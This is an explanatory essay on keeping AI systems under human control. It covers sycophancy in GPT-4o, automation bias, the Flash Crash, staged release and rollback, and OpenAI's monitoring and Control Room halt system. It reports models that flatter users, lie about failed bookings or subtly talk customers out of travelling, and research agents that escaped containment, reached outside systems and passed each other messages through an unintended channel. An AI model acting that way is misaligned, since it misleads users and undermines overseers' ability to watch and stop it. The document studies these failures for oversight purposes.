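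By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI did not publish how many of them used the faulty version. Restoring the old model was easier than undoing any impulsive decisions people had made on the faulty version's advice.

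### Is users' approval really to blame?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic model made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, so they might return to it more often and give it more of the positive feedback used to train later versions.

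*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the idea that people's preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. It traced sycophancy through the training of fully open models and concluded that most of it arises before the model learns from preferences, while it is learning from general text and from example answers that developers choose. It also argues that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers, who gain from the extra use, to users, who suffer the harm.

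This fits the other evidence better than it first appears to, because feedback can worsen a fault that a model already has. The model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment cleared a third of blamed posters before it learned from any simulated users, and learning from their approval then raised that share.

### Remedies and their limits

Changing predictions by less at each retraining can stop some loops from swinging. If the traffic app moves its forecast only halfway to the latest delay each time, the forecast goes from 0 to 5, then to 3.75, then to 4.06, and soon settles at 4 minutes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes more general methods that slow retraining in this way. But moving halfway wouldn't stop the video site's predictions from growing without limit when the influence factor is 1.5. When the factor is 0.5, predictions and viewing time would still settle at 20 minutes.

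Developers could also use better feedback. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve people's well-being, likewise traces sycophancy to rewards for short-term approval. Asking people later whether they are satisfied should help when they come to regret bad advice, but it won't help when the advice has changed what they want, because someone like Alice would still report that she was satisfied.

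Williams and colleagues tried to remove manipulation during training, with mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly while making the model look better on standard tests. Having another AI discard harmful conversations before training often worked better. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of travelling, which was harder for the second AI to recognise as harmful.

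Developers can test for sycophancy directly. OpenAI said it would add such tests, let volunteers try some versions early and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the mix of users in a model's training, and testing the model on cases where outsiders have already judged who was at fault. But a company that trains on real users can't easily find out how many of them privately want validation, and volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users do.

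Competition reduces each firm's power to steer people deliberately, but El and Zou's models became more misleading because they were competing for approval. Hardt and colleagues' mathematics helps explain how both can be true. As the number of similar firms grows, their models approach a stable point, which can still be bad for people. If many firms each retrain on the same audience's reactions, they may end up flattering that audience even though no firm could change the audience's tastes alone.

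The most direct remedy is to leave users' approval out of training, but that would discard useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated ones, so each trick that Cursor's coding model learns becomes a "bug report". This is a good argument for programming, where bad code eventually breaks, but a weaker one for personal advice. Someone wrongly told that a quarrel was the other person's fault may never find out, and may give the answer a thumbs-up. For such conversations, a company could use ratings to choose which answers its staff review, instead of training the model to maximise them, but staff could read only a tiny fraction of the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive.

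## What it takes for humans to be in control

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in Science, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people could lose control of a machine just by being slower than it. They might understand what it was doing only long after it had finished, when it would be too late to intervene, just as a driver who reacts too late hits a wall even if the brakes work. Wiener was responding to a common belief that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, so that they could always step in and change its course.

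Wiener could already cite checkers programs that learned from records of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had written them.

Norbert Wiener compared paralysis, in which a person can't move, with locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles work but the person gets no signals about the position of their limbs and so can't stand up. The owner of a fast machine may be like the person with ataxia, with an off switch that works but no way of knowing when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner without breaking down, by making six months' worth of bottles that nobody will buy. He concluded that if people can't interfere in time, they had better be sure that they have given the machine the purpose they really want.

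### Control, oversight and accountability

Control is the ability to make a system do what one decides, including stopping or changing it. Oversight is watching and checking a system, with the means to correct it. People often use the words control, oversight, influence, consent and accountability interchangeably, but a person can have any of the last four without having control.

Suppose a city buys an AI system to decide housing benefit claims, and the supplier runs it on its own computers. An inspector checks fifty decisions a month and can reverse the wrong ones. This is oversight, but the inspector can't stop the system or change how it decides thousands of other claims. The supplier trains each new version partly on claimants' complaints, so claimants influence the system, though none of them can choose the result. They also consented to automated decisions by ticking a box, perhaps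 because the alternative was a six-month wait. The city's head of housing is accountable for the system and will have to resign if it fails, but only the supplier can switch it off, so the person with the most control may be one of the supplier's engineers, unknown to the claimants.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to say what control requires came out of a debate about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Many governments agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had explained in detail what this meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions into an account of such control with two necessary conditions.

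The first condition is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. One example of failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Besides getting good results, a system must be one that would have behaved differently, in the right way, if the facts or the reasons had been different. A weapon that spares a school because the building happens to be the wrong shape for a target also fails this condition.

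The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will be held responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone means well, but no single person meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

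On this account, a person can be in control from a distance, while someone who is there but only presses a button whenever a light comes on is not. The philosopher Peter Asaro held that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another scholar, Roorda, thought commanders only had to follow proper targeting procedures before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are adequate. Before a single mission, a commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the laws of war and its resistance to hacking.

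One difficulty is deciding whose reasons should count. In applying their theory to self-driving cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give priority to society's traffic rules over one driver's reading of them. There are no comparable shared rules for a chatbot whose millions of users disagree about politics and religion, so two people could accept the theory completely and still disagree about whether the chatbot is under control.

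The theory also counts some terrible uses of machines as controlled. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rightly accept this, because a machine used by a criminal is still under human control. Human control therefore offers no protection against the elite that Harari feared.

A more serious problem is that the theory explains responsibility better than it explains power. Neither condition requires that anyone be able to stop the system once it is running. A missile that nobody can recall could satisfy both, but its designers could not intervene if it met something they had not foreseen. The conditions also do not address where people's reasons come from. The assistant that soothed Alice out of her diet would respond perfectly to the wishes she has now, even though it helped change them.

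### Five conditions

Wiener's warning and these last two problems suggest that people need five things to control a system while it runs. Copying, connection, updating and persuasion each make some of those things harder to get.

| Condition | Main source of strain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the system is doing | Connection | OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages about one problem |
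| Having time to act | Copying and updating | Cursor could release a new version of its coding agent every five hours |
| Having a means that works on every copy | Copying | Developers can't recall open-weight models |
| Being able to judge the result | Connection and updating | A fault can grow over several updates that each look fine |
| Judging independently of the system | Persuasion | Users in OpenAI's trial liked the version that flattered people |

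Copying shortens the time available because many copies can do harm at once. If N copies each act once every s seconds, and people take T seconds to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the copies, then

actions before the stop = N × T / s

Suppose people need five minutes to notice and stop a faulty AI system, and each copy of it acts every ten seconds. One copy takes 30 actions before they stop it, and 100,000 copies take 3 million. Connecting the copies to a network can help, since one command may reach all of them, as when Waymo told its whole fleet to park. But people may spend most of the five minutes noticing the fault, and a faster command doesn't shorten that time.

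Whether the fourth condition can be met depends heavily on the kind of work. A computer could check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof line by line, so people could rely on the result without following the agents' reasoning. There is no comparable check for a plan to reorganise a hospital, and the first clear evidence of a mistake may come a year later.

People can easily lose the fifth without noticing. A manager who is unsure about a chatbot's plan might ask the chatbot to list the plan's weaknesses, or ask another copy for a second opinion. The chatbot may leave out a weakness it missed when it made the plan, and the other copy will probably miss it too.

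### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. If the agent needs an employee to approve each refund, the employee is in the loop. If the agent pays refunds by itself while the employee watches and can stop it, the employee is on the loop. If nobody can step in before the money goes out, people are out of the loop, even if they review the refunds later.

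These terms specify when a person can act, but not whether they have what they need to act well. If the agent prepares 10,000 refunds a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the shop needs 83 hours of checking a day, or more than ten full-time employees. One employee could approve them all at three seconds each. Both arrangements put a human in the loop, but in the second the employee approves refunds almost automatically. The shop might do better to have the employee carefully check only refunds above £500 and watch the rest for unusual patterns.

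### Do people in the loop correct machines?

Governments have often relied on human oversight to make algorithms safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. Green argues that these policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and by shifting blame to staff who had little power over it, as with an arrest in Detroit.

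The main problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants believed that the suggestions came from an AI system. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors, and sceptics caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference.

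An employer could act on the first result by making "reject" as easy to click as "accept". The second is harder to act on, because people who apply for a job supervising AI may well be those who like AI most.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. They switched to follow wrong advice 9.0% of the time in one group (143 cases) and 3.9% in the other (20 cases). These rates are fairly low, but the design may have helped, since having people decide before they see the advice is a known way to reduce over-reliance. The study also measured only errors of commission, while someone who watches a quiet screen all day is more at risk of errors of omission.

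Nine of the 13 studies that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares on this point found the bias. Several of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. This is a good reason not to apply the results for online workers directly to surgeons or pilots. But the failure of Beck and colleagues' bonuses suggests that a financial stake alone won't make people careful.

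Other remedies also have mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations of the AI's answer can increase over-reliance, and reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. It is also unclear whether giving people more time would help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

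A system that is nearly always right is especially hard to supervise, a problem that *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied with human judges. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a system's errors but wrongly overrules 3% of its correct decisions. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer removes 30 and adds about 29, leaving 49. If a better system makes only 10, the reviewer removes 6 and adds about 30, leaving 34. A company that looked only at the error rate would dismiss this reviewer. But the company may want a reviewer in place in case the system starts making 500 errors in 1,000, and someone who has spent a year agreeing with the system may be slow to notice the change.

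### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, trading programs moved prices faster than people could understand them. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length.

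At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

High trading volume doesn't necessarily mean there are many willing buyers. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, a rule to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume means selling 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and the volume doubles, the rule means selling 18,000, even though no new buyers have appeared. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, absorbed some of the contracts at first. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than about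 6,000.

By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

The pause did not cover individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Most prices returned to normal soon after 3:00.

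In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech giving personal views, SEC adviser Berman (2010) explains why people did so little. E-mini traders could see only the offers close to the current price, which looked stable all morning and for most of the afternoon. But the total number of contracts that traders were offering to buy fell from about 100,000 in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. Share traders told investigators that they couldn't tell whether prices were really falling so fast or their data were wrong, and many stopped trading. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% at one point and, with too few buyers, were down 36% a minute later.

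Many firms had their own automatic pauses, but these started at different times, and each firm that withdrew left fewer buyers for the rest. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. Investigators needed three months to gather and analyse the data on share trading, so they could explain the event only long after it happened, as Wiener had predicted.

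CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the five-second pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders and led to the recovery. The company had an interest in crediting the pause, but some evidence supports its view. The mutual fund's program sold its other 40,000 contracts after 2:45, while prices were rising, so an end to its selling didn't cause the recovery. Buyers might still have returned without the pause, and one event isn't enough to tell whether they would have.

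### Is a limit set in advance a form of human control?

The market paused on May 6 because of a rule people had written beforehand, without anyone deciding that day to pause it. If a chain of automatic orders was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, the software would stop trades for five seconds while still accepting new orders, then restart trading with an auction.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, this could count as human control, because people who understood the danger chose the response. It would be strange to say they had less control than an official with a hand on a switch, who would have needed more than five seconds just to understand what was happening.

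But people had also written the mutual fund's rule in advance. They chose the 9% and chose not to limit price or time, and the rule helped cause the crash. So writing a rule in advance is not enough for control. The exchange's rule was based on what people cared about, a sudden fall in price, while the fund's rule was based on volume, on the assumption that volume showed buyers were available. The exchange's pause also gave traders a chance to reconsider, though five seconds is so short that programs probably made many of the decisions.

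Setting a limit in advance therefore gives people real but narrow control. They don't need time to react when the danger arrives, but the limit works only against dangers that somebody foresaw. The exchange had foreseen a cascade in the E-mini, but no equivalent rule covered all the shares that collapsed minutes later. People also need to be able to revise the limit. Within months, the SEC had approved a trial of trading pauses for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% in five minutes.

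### A fleet with a person in every loop

Suppose 400 hospitals each use 100 vials of an anaesthetic a week, and each has a copy of the same purchasing agent. A factory fire will delay new supplies by a week. The wholesaler has 60,000 vials, more than enough for the 40,000 the hospitals will need. Every copy reads the news on the same morning and recommends ordering two extra weeks' supply, or 300 vials in all. A pharmacist at each hospital considers the order, finds it sensible and approves it. The first 200 hospitals to order take all 60,000 vials, and the other 200 get none.

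Each pharmacist knew what the agent was proposing, had time to refuse, and could judge whether the order suited that hospital, so the hospitals controlled their own orders. But nobody was adding up the 400 orders, so nobody knew what was being proposed overall or had control over the shortage.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account correctly implies that humans were not in control here. The tracking condition fails because the agents responded to each hospital's own reason for ordering, but not to the reason all the hospitals shared, which was to keep patients supplied. The tracing condition also fails, because no person understood what 400 copies would do together.

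People also hoard without AI, so the agents aren't the whole cause. But 400 human buyers would have heard the news at different times and disagreed about how much to order, and some would have done nothing. Identical copies that receive the same news are much more likely to act alike. Connecting the copies might have prevented the shortage, because they could have seen one another's orders and divided the stock.

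The company that runs the agents could also set a limit, such as holding all orders for review if the total rises 50% above normal. The orders in this case were three times the normal amount, so the limit would have triggered a review. The reviewer would then need the authority to cut orders that 400 pharmacists had already approved. Preventing the shortage would require each hospital to give up some control over its supplies.

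## How updates and large groups of agents are supervised and stopped

The company that sold 400 hospitals their purchasing agent would probably have tested it first, perhaps on a thousand past orders. A good result would show that one version of the agent, with one set of instructions and tools, handled those orders well. It would show little about next month's version, and nothing about what happens when 400 copies run on the same morning.

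### What a test before release covers

A good test result may no longer hold after a change to the system's weights, instructions, tools or stored notes. Abbas and colleagues warn that an update can change previously checked behaviour without anyone noticing, so they recommend regression tests, which repeat old requests on each new version.

Small risks add up when updates are frequent. Suppose a company releases a version every five hours, as Cursor could with its coding agent, and each release has a 1% chance of breaking something that earlier tests had covered. That is about 34 releases a week, so the chance that at least one breaks something in a week is 1 − 0.99³⁴, or 29%.

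Developers set out in their safety policies when they will test their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to test models during training and both before and after deployment, and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. A product that changed every five hours would go through more than 850 versions in six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration makes the model riskier. For fast-changing products, this requirement matters much more than the six-month review.

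### Abilities gained outside the model

In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Arthur Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that testing models before release is becoming less effective even when the weights stay fixed. Most AI safety rules are what they call model-level governance, in which developers measure what a model can do and then add safeguards to match. This approach is based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. Laws are often based on it too. For example, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of computing power used in training to determine which models face extra duties.

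Goemans and colleagues describe three ways in which a system can gain abilities after that training:

- Inference gain comes from letting the model compute for longer on each task. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gain comes from the tools, instructions and other agents around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.
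- Asset gain comes from something the developer never had, such as a government's classified data.

All three are cheap compared with training a leading model, and once somebody publishes a good way to combine a model with tools, anyone can copy it. The developer therefore can't foresee everything that customers will get its model to do. Robots, continual learning and the combined effects of many deployed systems may make this even harder to foresee.

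Developers can adapt their tests to some extent. They can test what someone with a given budget could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. They can also retest released models when new techniques appear, and forecast how much those techniques will add to what the models can do. But Goemans and colleagues also want governments and companies to consider more than the model itself.

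| Approach | Who has to act | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System governance | Companies that build on other firms' models | Testing a coding assistant that is far more capable than the model inside it | Finding the few risky products among a huge number |
| Entity governance | The developer as an organisation | Safety committees, reporting channels, licences | It can turn into box-ticking, and licences favour established firms |
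| Agent governance | Whoever builds, deploys or connects agents | Agent identities, access limits, tests of whole groups | Tests of groups are still immature |
| Cloud governance | Companies that rent out computing power | Checking who customers are and watching for unusual use | Privacy law, and heavy use that is perfectly legitimate |

Another proposed safeguard is societal resilience, which means preparing for harm that other safeguards fail to prevent. For example, companies that make custom DNA can screen orders, whichever AI system the customer used to design the sequence.

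One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do, since most of the striking gains from tools came from leading models. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run supports this, because the company started it after a jump in the model's own ability. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people become able to do something dangerous as ordinary models improve, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models. They want the new approaches to supplement model testing, and concede that some may prove unworkable. Some would also move duties from developers such as Google to their customers, which gives the Google researchers an interest in the conclusion. However, a customer who adds powerful tools to a model is often the only one who can test the combined system.

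### Why NIST wants constant updates

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no set of guardrails can be good enough for a developer to leave alone. Guardrails here include filters, monitoring and training to refuse.

The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev first assumes a system that accepts messages of any length and has unlimited computing power. A forbidden message can always be made longer without changing what it asks for, so there are infinitely many. A "checker" stands for all the guardrails together, and it accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The statement in question is "every program that outputs this message is longer than n". The proof then runs as follows:

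1. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one message. The statement must therefore be true of some forbidden messages.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all messages and proofs, and outputs the first message for which the checker accepts a proof.
3. This search program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. For an n of one million, that is 20 bits. When n is large, the search program is much shorter than n.
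4. A short program would then output a message that no short program can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, although it is true.

A second version covers real systems, which accept messages of limited length. It assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible harmful messages.

NIST draws the broader conclusion that some message will always get past any finite set of guardrails, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. The checker can't verify a statement about how short a program could produce a message, but a filter can block the message without knowing that. For example, a filter that blocked every message would meet the theorem's conditions and let nothing harmful through. That filter would be useless, so the practical question is whether a filter can stop all harmful requests and still admit ordinary ones.

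Experience is the better evidence on that question. Vassilev points out that human language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to foresee every phrasing, and cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. This record would justify NIST's policy even without the theorem. The policy calls for teams that constantly look for weaknesses before attackers find them, frequent updates to fix what the teams find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. It aims to make finding a new weakness require more resources than attackers have.

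This advice makes the first problem harder, because every new guardrail is also an update. A filter added to block questions about poisons might also block a nurse's question about an overdose. Frequent security fixes also complicate rollback, because restoring an older version brings back the weaknesses fixed since then. A company can reduce this problem by keeping its filters separate from the model, so that it can restore the old weights and keep the current filters.

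### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, checks for problems, then extends it to 10% and finally to everyone. Even a small first stage can reveal a rare fault. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 conversations. But somebody still has to recognise it as a fault, and users in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o seemed to like the version that flattered people.

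A small trial also can't reveal harm that appears only when everyone has the new version. If 1% of the 400 hospitals had tried the purchasing agent first, those four hospitals would have ordered a total of 800 extra vials. The wholesaler had 20,000 to spare, so the trial would have caused no shortage.

OpenAI now divides the whole life of a model into three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 18, 2026). A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI says this has slowed its releases, and that it held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

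Moving a model from research to employee use is risky because a faulty model could damage the systems that OpenAI uses to build and supervise models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the most detailed account of the document, describes this second stage, in which a model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model on replays of earlier coding sessions to see how it would behave in real work.

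Training is a long series of updates, so a review at the end may come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any leading model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

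Rolling back a faulty update helps only if the company has kept the old version and runs the copies itself. OpenAI took about a day to roll back an update to GPT-4o. Even after a rollback, the old model may read notes that the faulty one saved.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators faced the problem of updates early, because a device that keeps improving would otherwise need a new approval for each update. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

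Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that found only 93% could not be released. The manufacturer would need to submit a new application for a version that also looks for tumours, because the plan covers only strokes.

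The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and many medical devices. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

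Both laws thus reward companies for deciding beforehand which changes they will make. The FDA reviews the company's plan, whereas many providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act assess themselves. High-risk medical devices are an exception, since an independent body has to examine them.

The AI Act also regulates systems while they are in use. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The video site created this kind of loop when it learned from viewing habits it had helped create. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, overrule its output and stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Those people must also be made aware of automation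 bias. Awareness alone does little to help a clerk who has three seconds per decision, and the article sets no minimum time for a check.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for products. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began earlier, on August 2, 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets these duties for models it has released and, in some cases, for internal models that might evade oversight.

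A change plan works for the stroke program because the manufacturer can define and measure a good result. Nobody can write a comparable test for everything people ask a chatbot. A company could still write plans for narrower parts of its service, such as the doses the chatbot gives for common drugs.

### Watching and limiting many agents

Whoever runs a large group of agents has several ordinary tools for supervising it. The hospitals' shortage shows what each would have contributed.

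Logs record what agents do, but each hospital's log would have shown only one sensible order. Only a combined log would have shown that the orders totaled 120,000 vials when the wholesaler had 60,000. Logs also cover only the channels that somebody thought to record, and they are most useful afterwards, for investigating what happened.

An agent identity is a label that ties each agent to its owner and, ideally, to its model and version. With these labels, the wholesaler could have seen that all 400 orders came from copies of one agent and treated them as a single decision made 400 times. Goemans and colleagues include unique identities in their agent governance, along with access limits and common rules for how agents communicate. An identity establishes who is responsible for an agent but doesn't prevent the agent from making bad decisions. It also helps little if the agent acts through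 an employee's account, because its actions then look like the employee's.

Permissions limit what an agent can reach or do. Abbas and colleagues recommend separating the ability to write from the authority to act, so that an assistant can draft a letter about a refund but can't issue the refund without another check. Permissions prevent harm without anyone having to notice it first. They do little about actions that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. For example, any reasonable limit for a hospital would have allowed an order for 300 vials.

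A rate limit caps how much agents can do in a given time, which gives people longer to react. But limits on each agent can still allow a large total. If 10,000 agents may each send ten messages an hour, together they can send 100,000 an hour. A cap on the total would be safer but would also slow useful work.

Automatic pauses, like the five-second one in the Flash Crash, stop activity when a measurement passes a set limit, so they miss problems that don't affect that measurement. Stopping can also do harm. If a pause had held up the anaesthetic orders over a weekend, a hospital that was really running out would have needed a way to buy anaesthetic by telephone.

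All these tools need spare computing power or staff, which may run short when the agents are busiest. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its limits may respond to heavy demand by switching off a check.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that agents that were supposed to be kept apart had also left one another messages through an internal service built for something else. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and rebuilt its controls.

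OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. Under its new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert is serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. Pausing when staff are uncertain is the right default. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

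The next failure tested the new system on September 20, when an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that the "kill switch failed". OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

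OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company built to stop jobs faster. The system tracks all the jobs in which OpenAI's researchers run models. When staff or a monitor decide to stop a job, its number goes on a list. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks the list and refuses. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permission, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove. The refusal happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop command into a program.

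Ten thousand agents that each act once every ten seconds would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds, compared with 9 million in two and a half hours. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI has removed the need for that decision in one case. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff.

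The halt covers research. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the public services run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for withdrawing a model. Control Room also can't recall a message that an agent has already sent.

For leading models, the halt also "fails closed", meaning that the research models stop producing output if Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it. OpenAI is extending this to its other research. This is sensible for research, because stopping an experiment mainly wastes time and money. A robotaxi needs a more careful design, because a car that stops in the middle of a junction may block an ambulance.

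Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, although two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the July incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need for a pause with its own models as long as its existing safeguards held.

### Should the law require an off switch?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown requirement covered training and any copies under the developers' control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

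Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Goemans and colleagues' argument gives this objection some support, since a smaller model with good tools can match a larger one. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to have an off switch.

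EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and that the state is asking the court to require safeguards.

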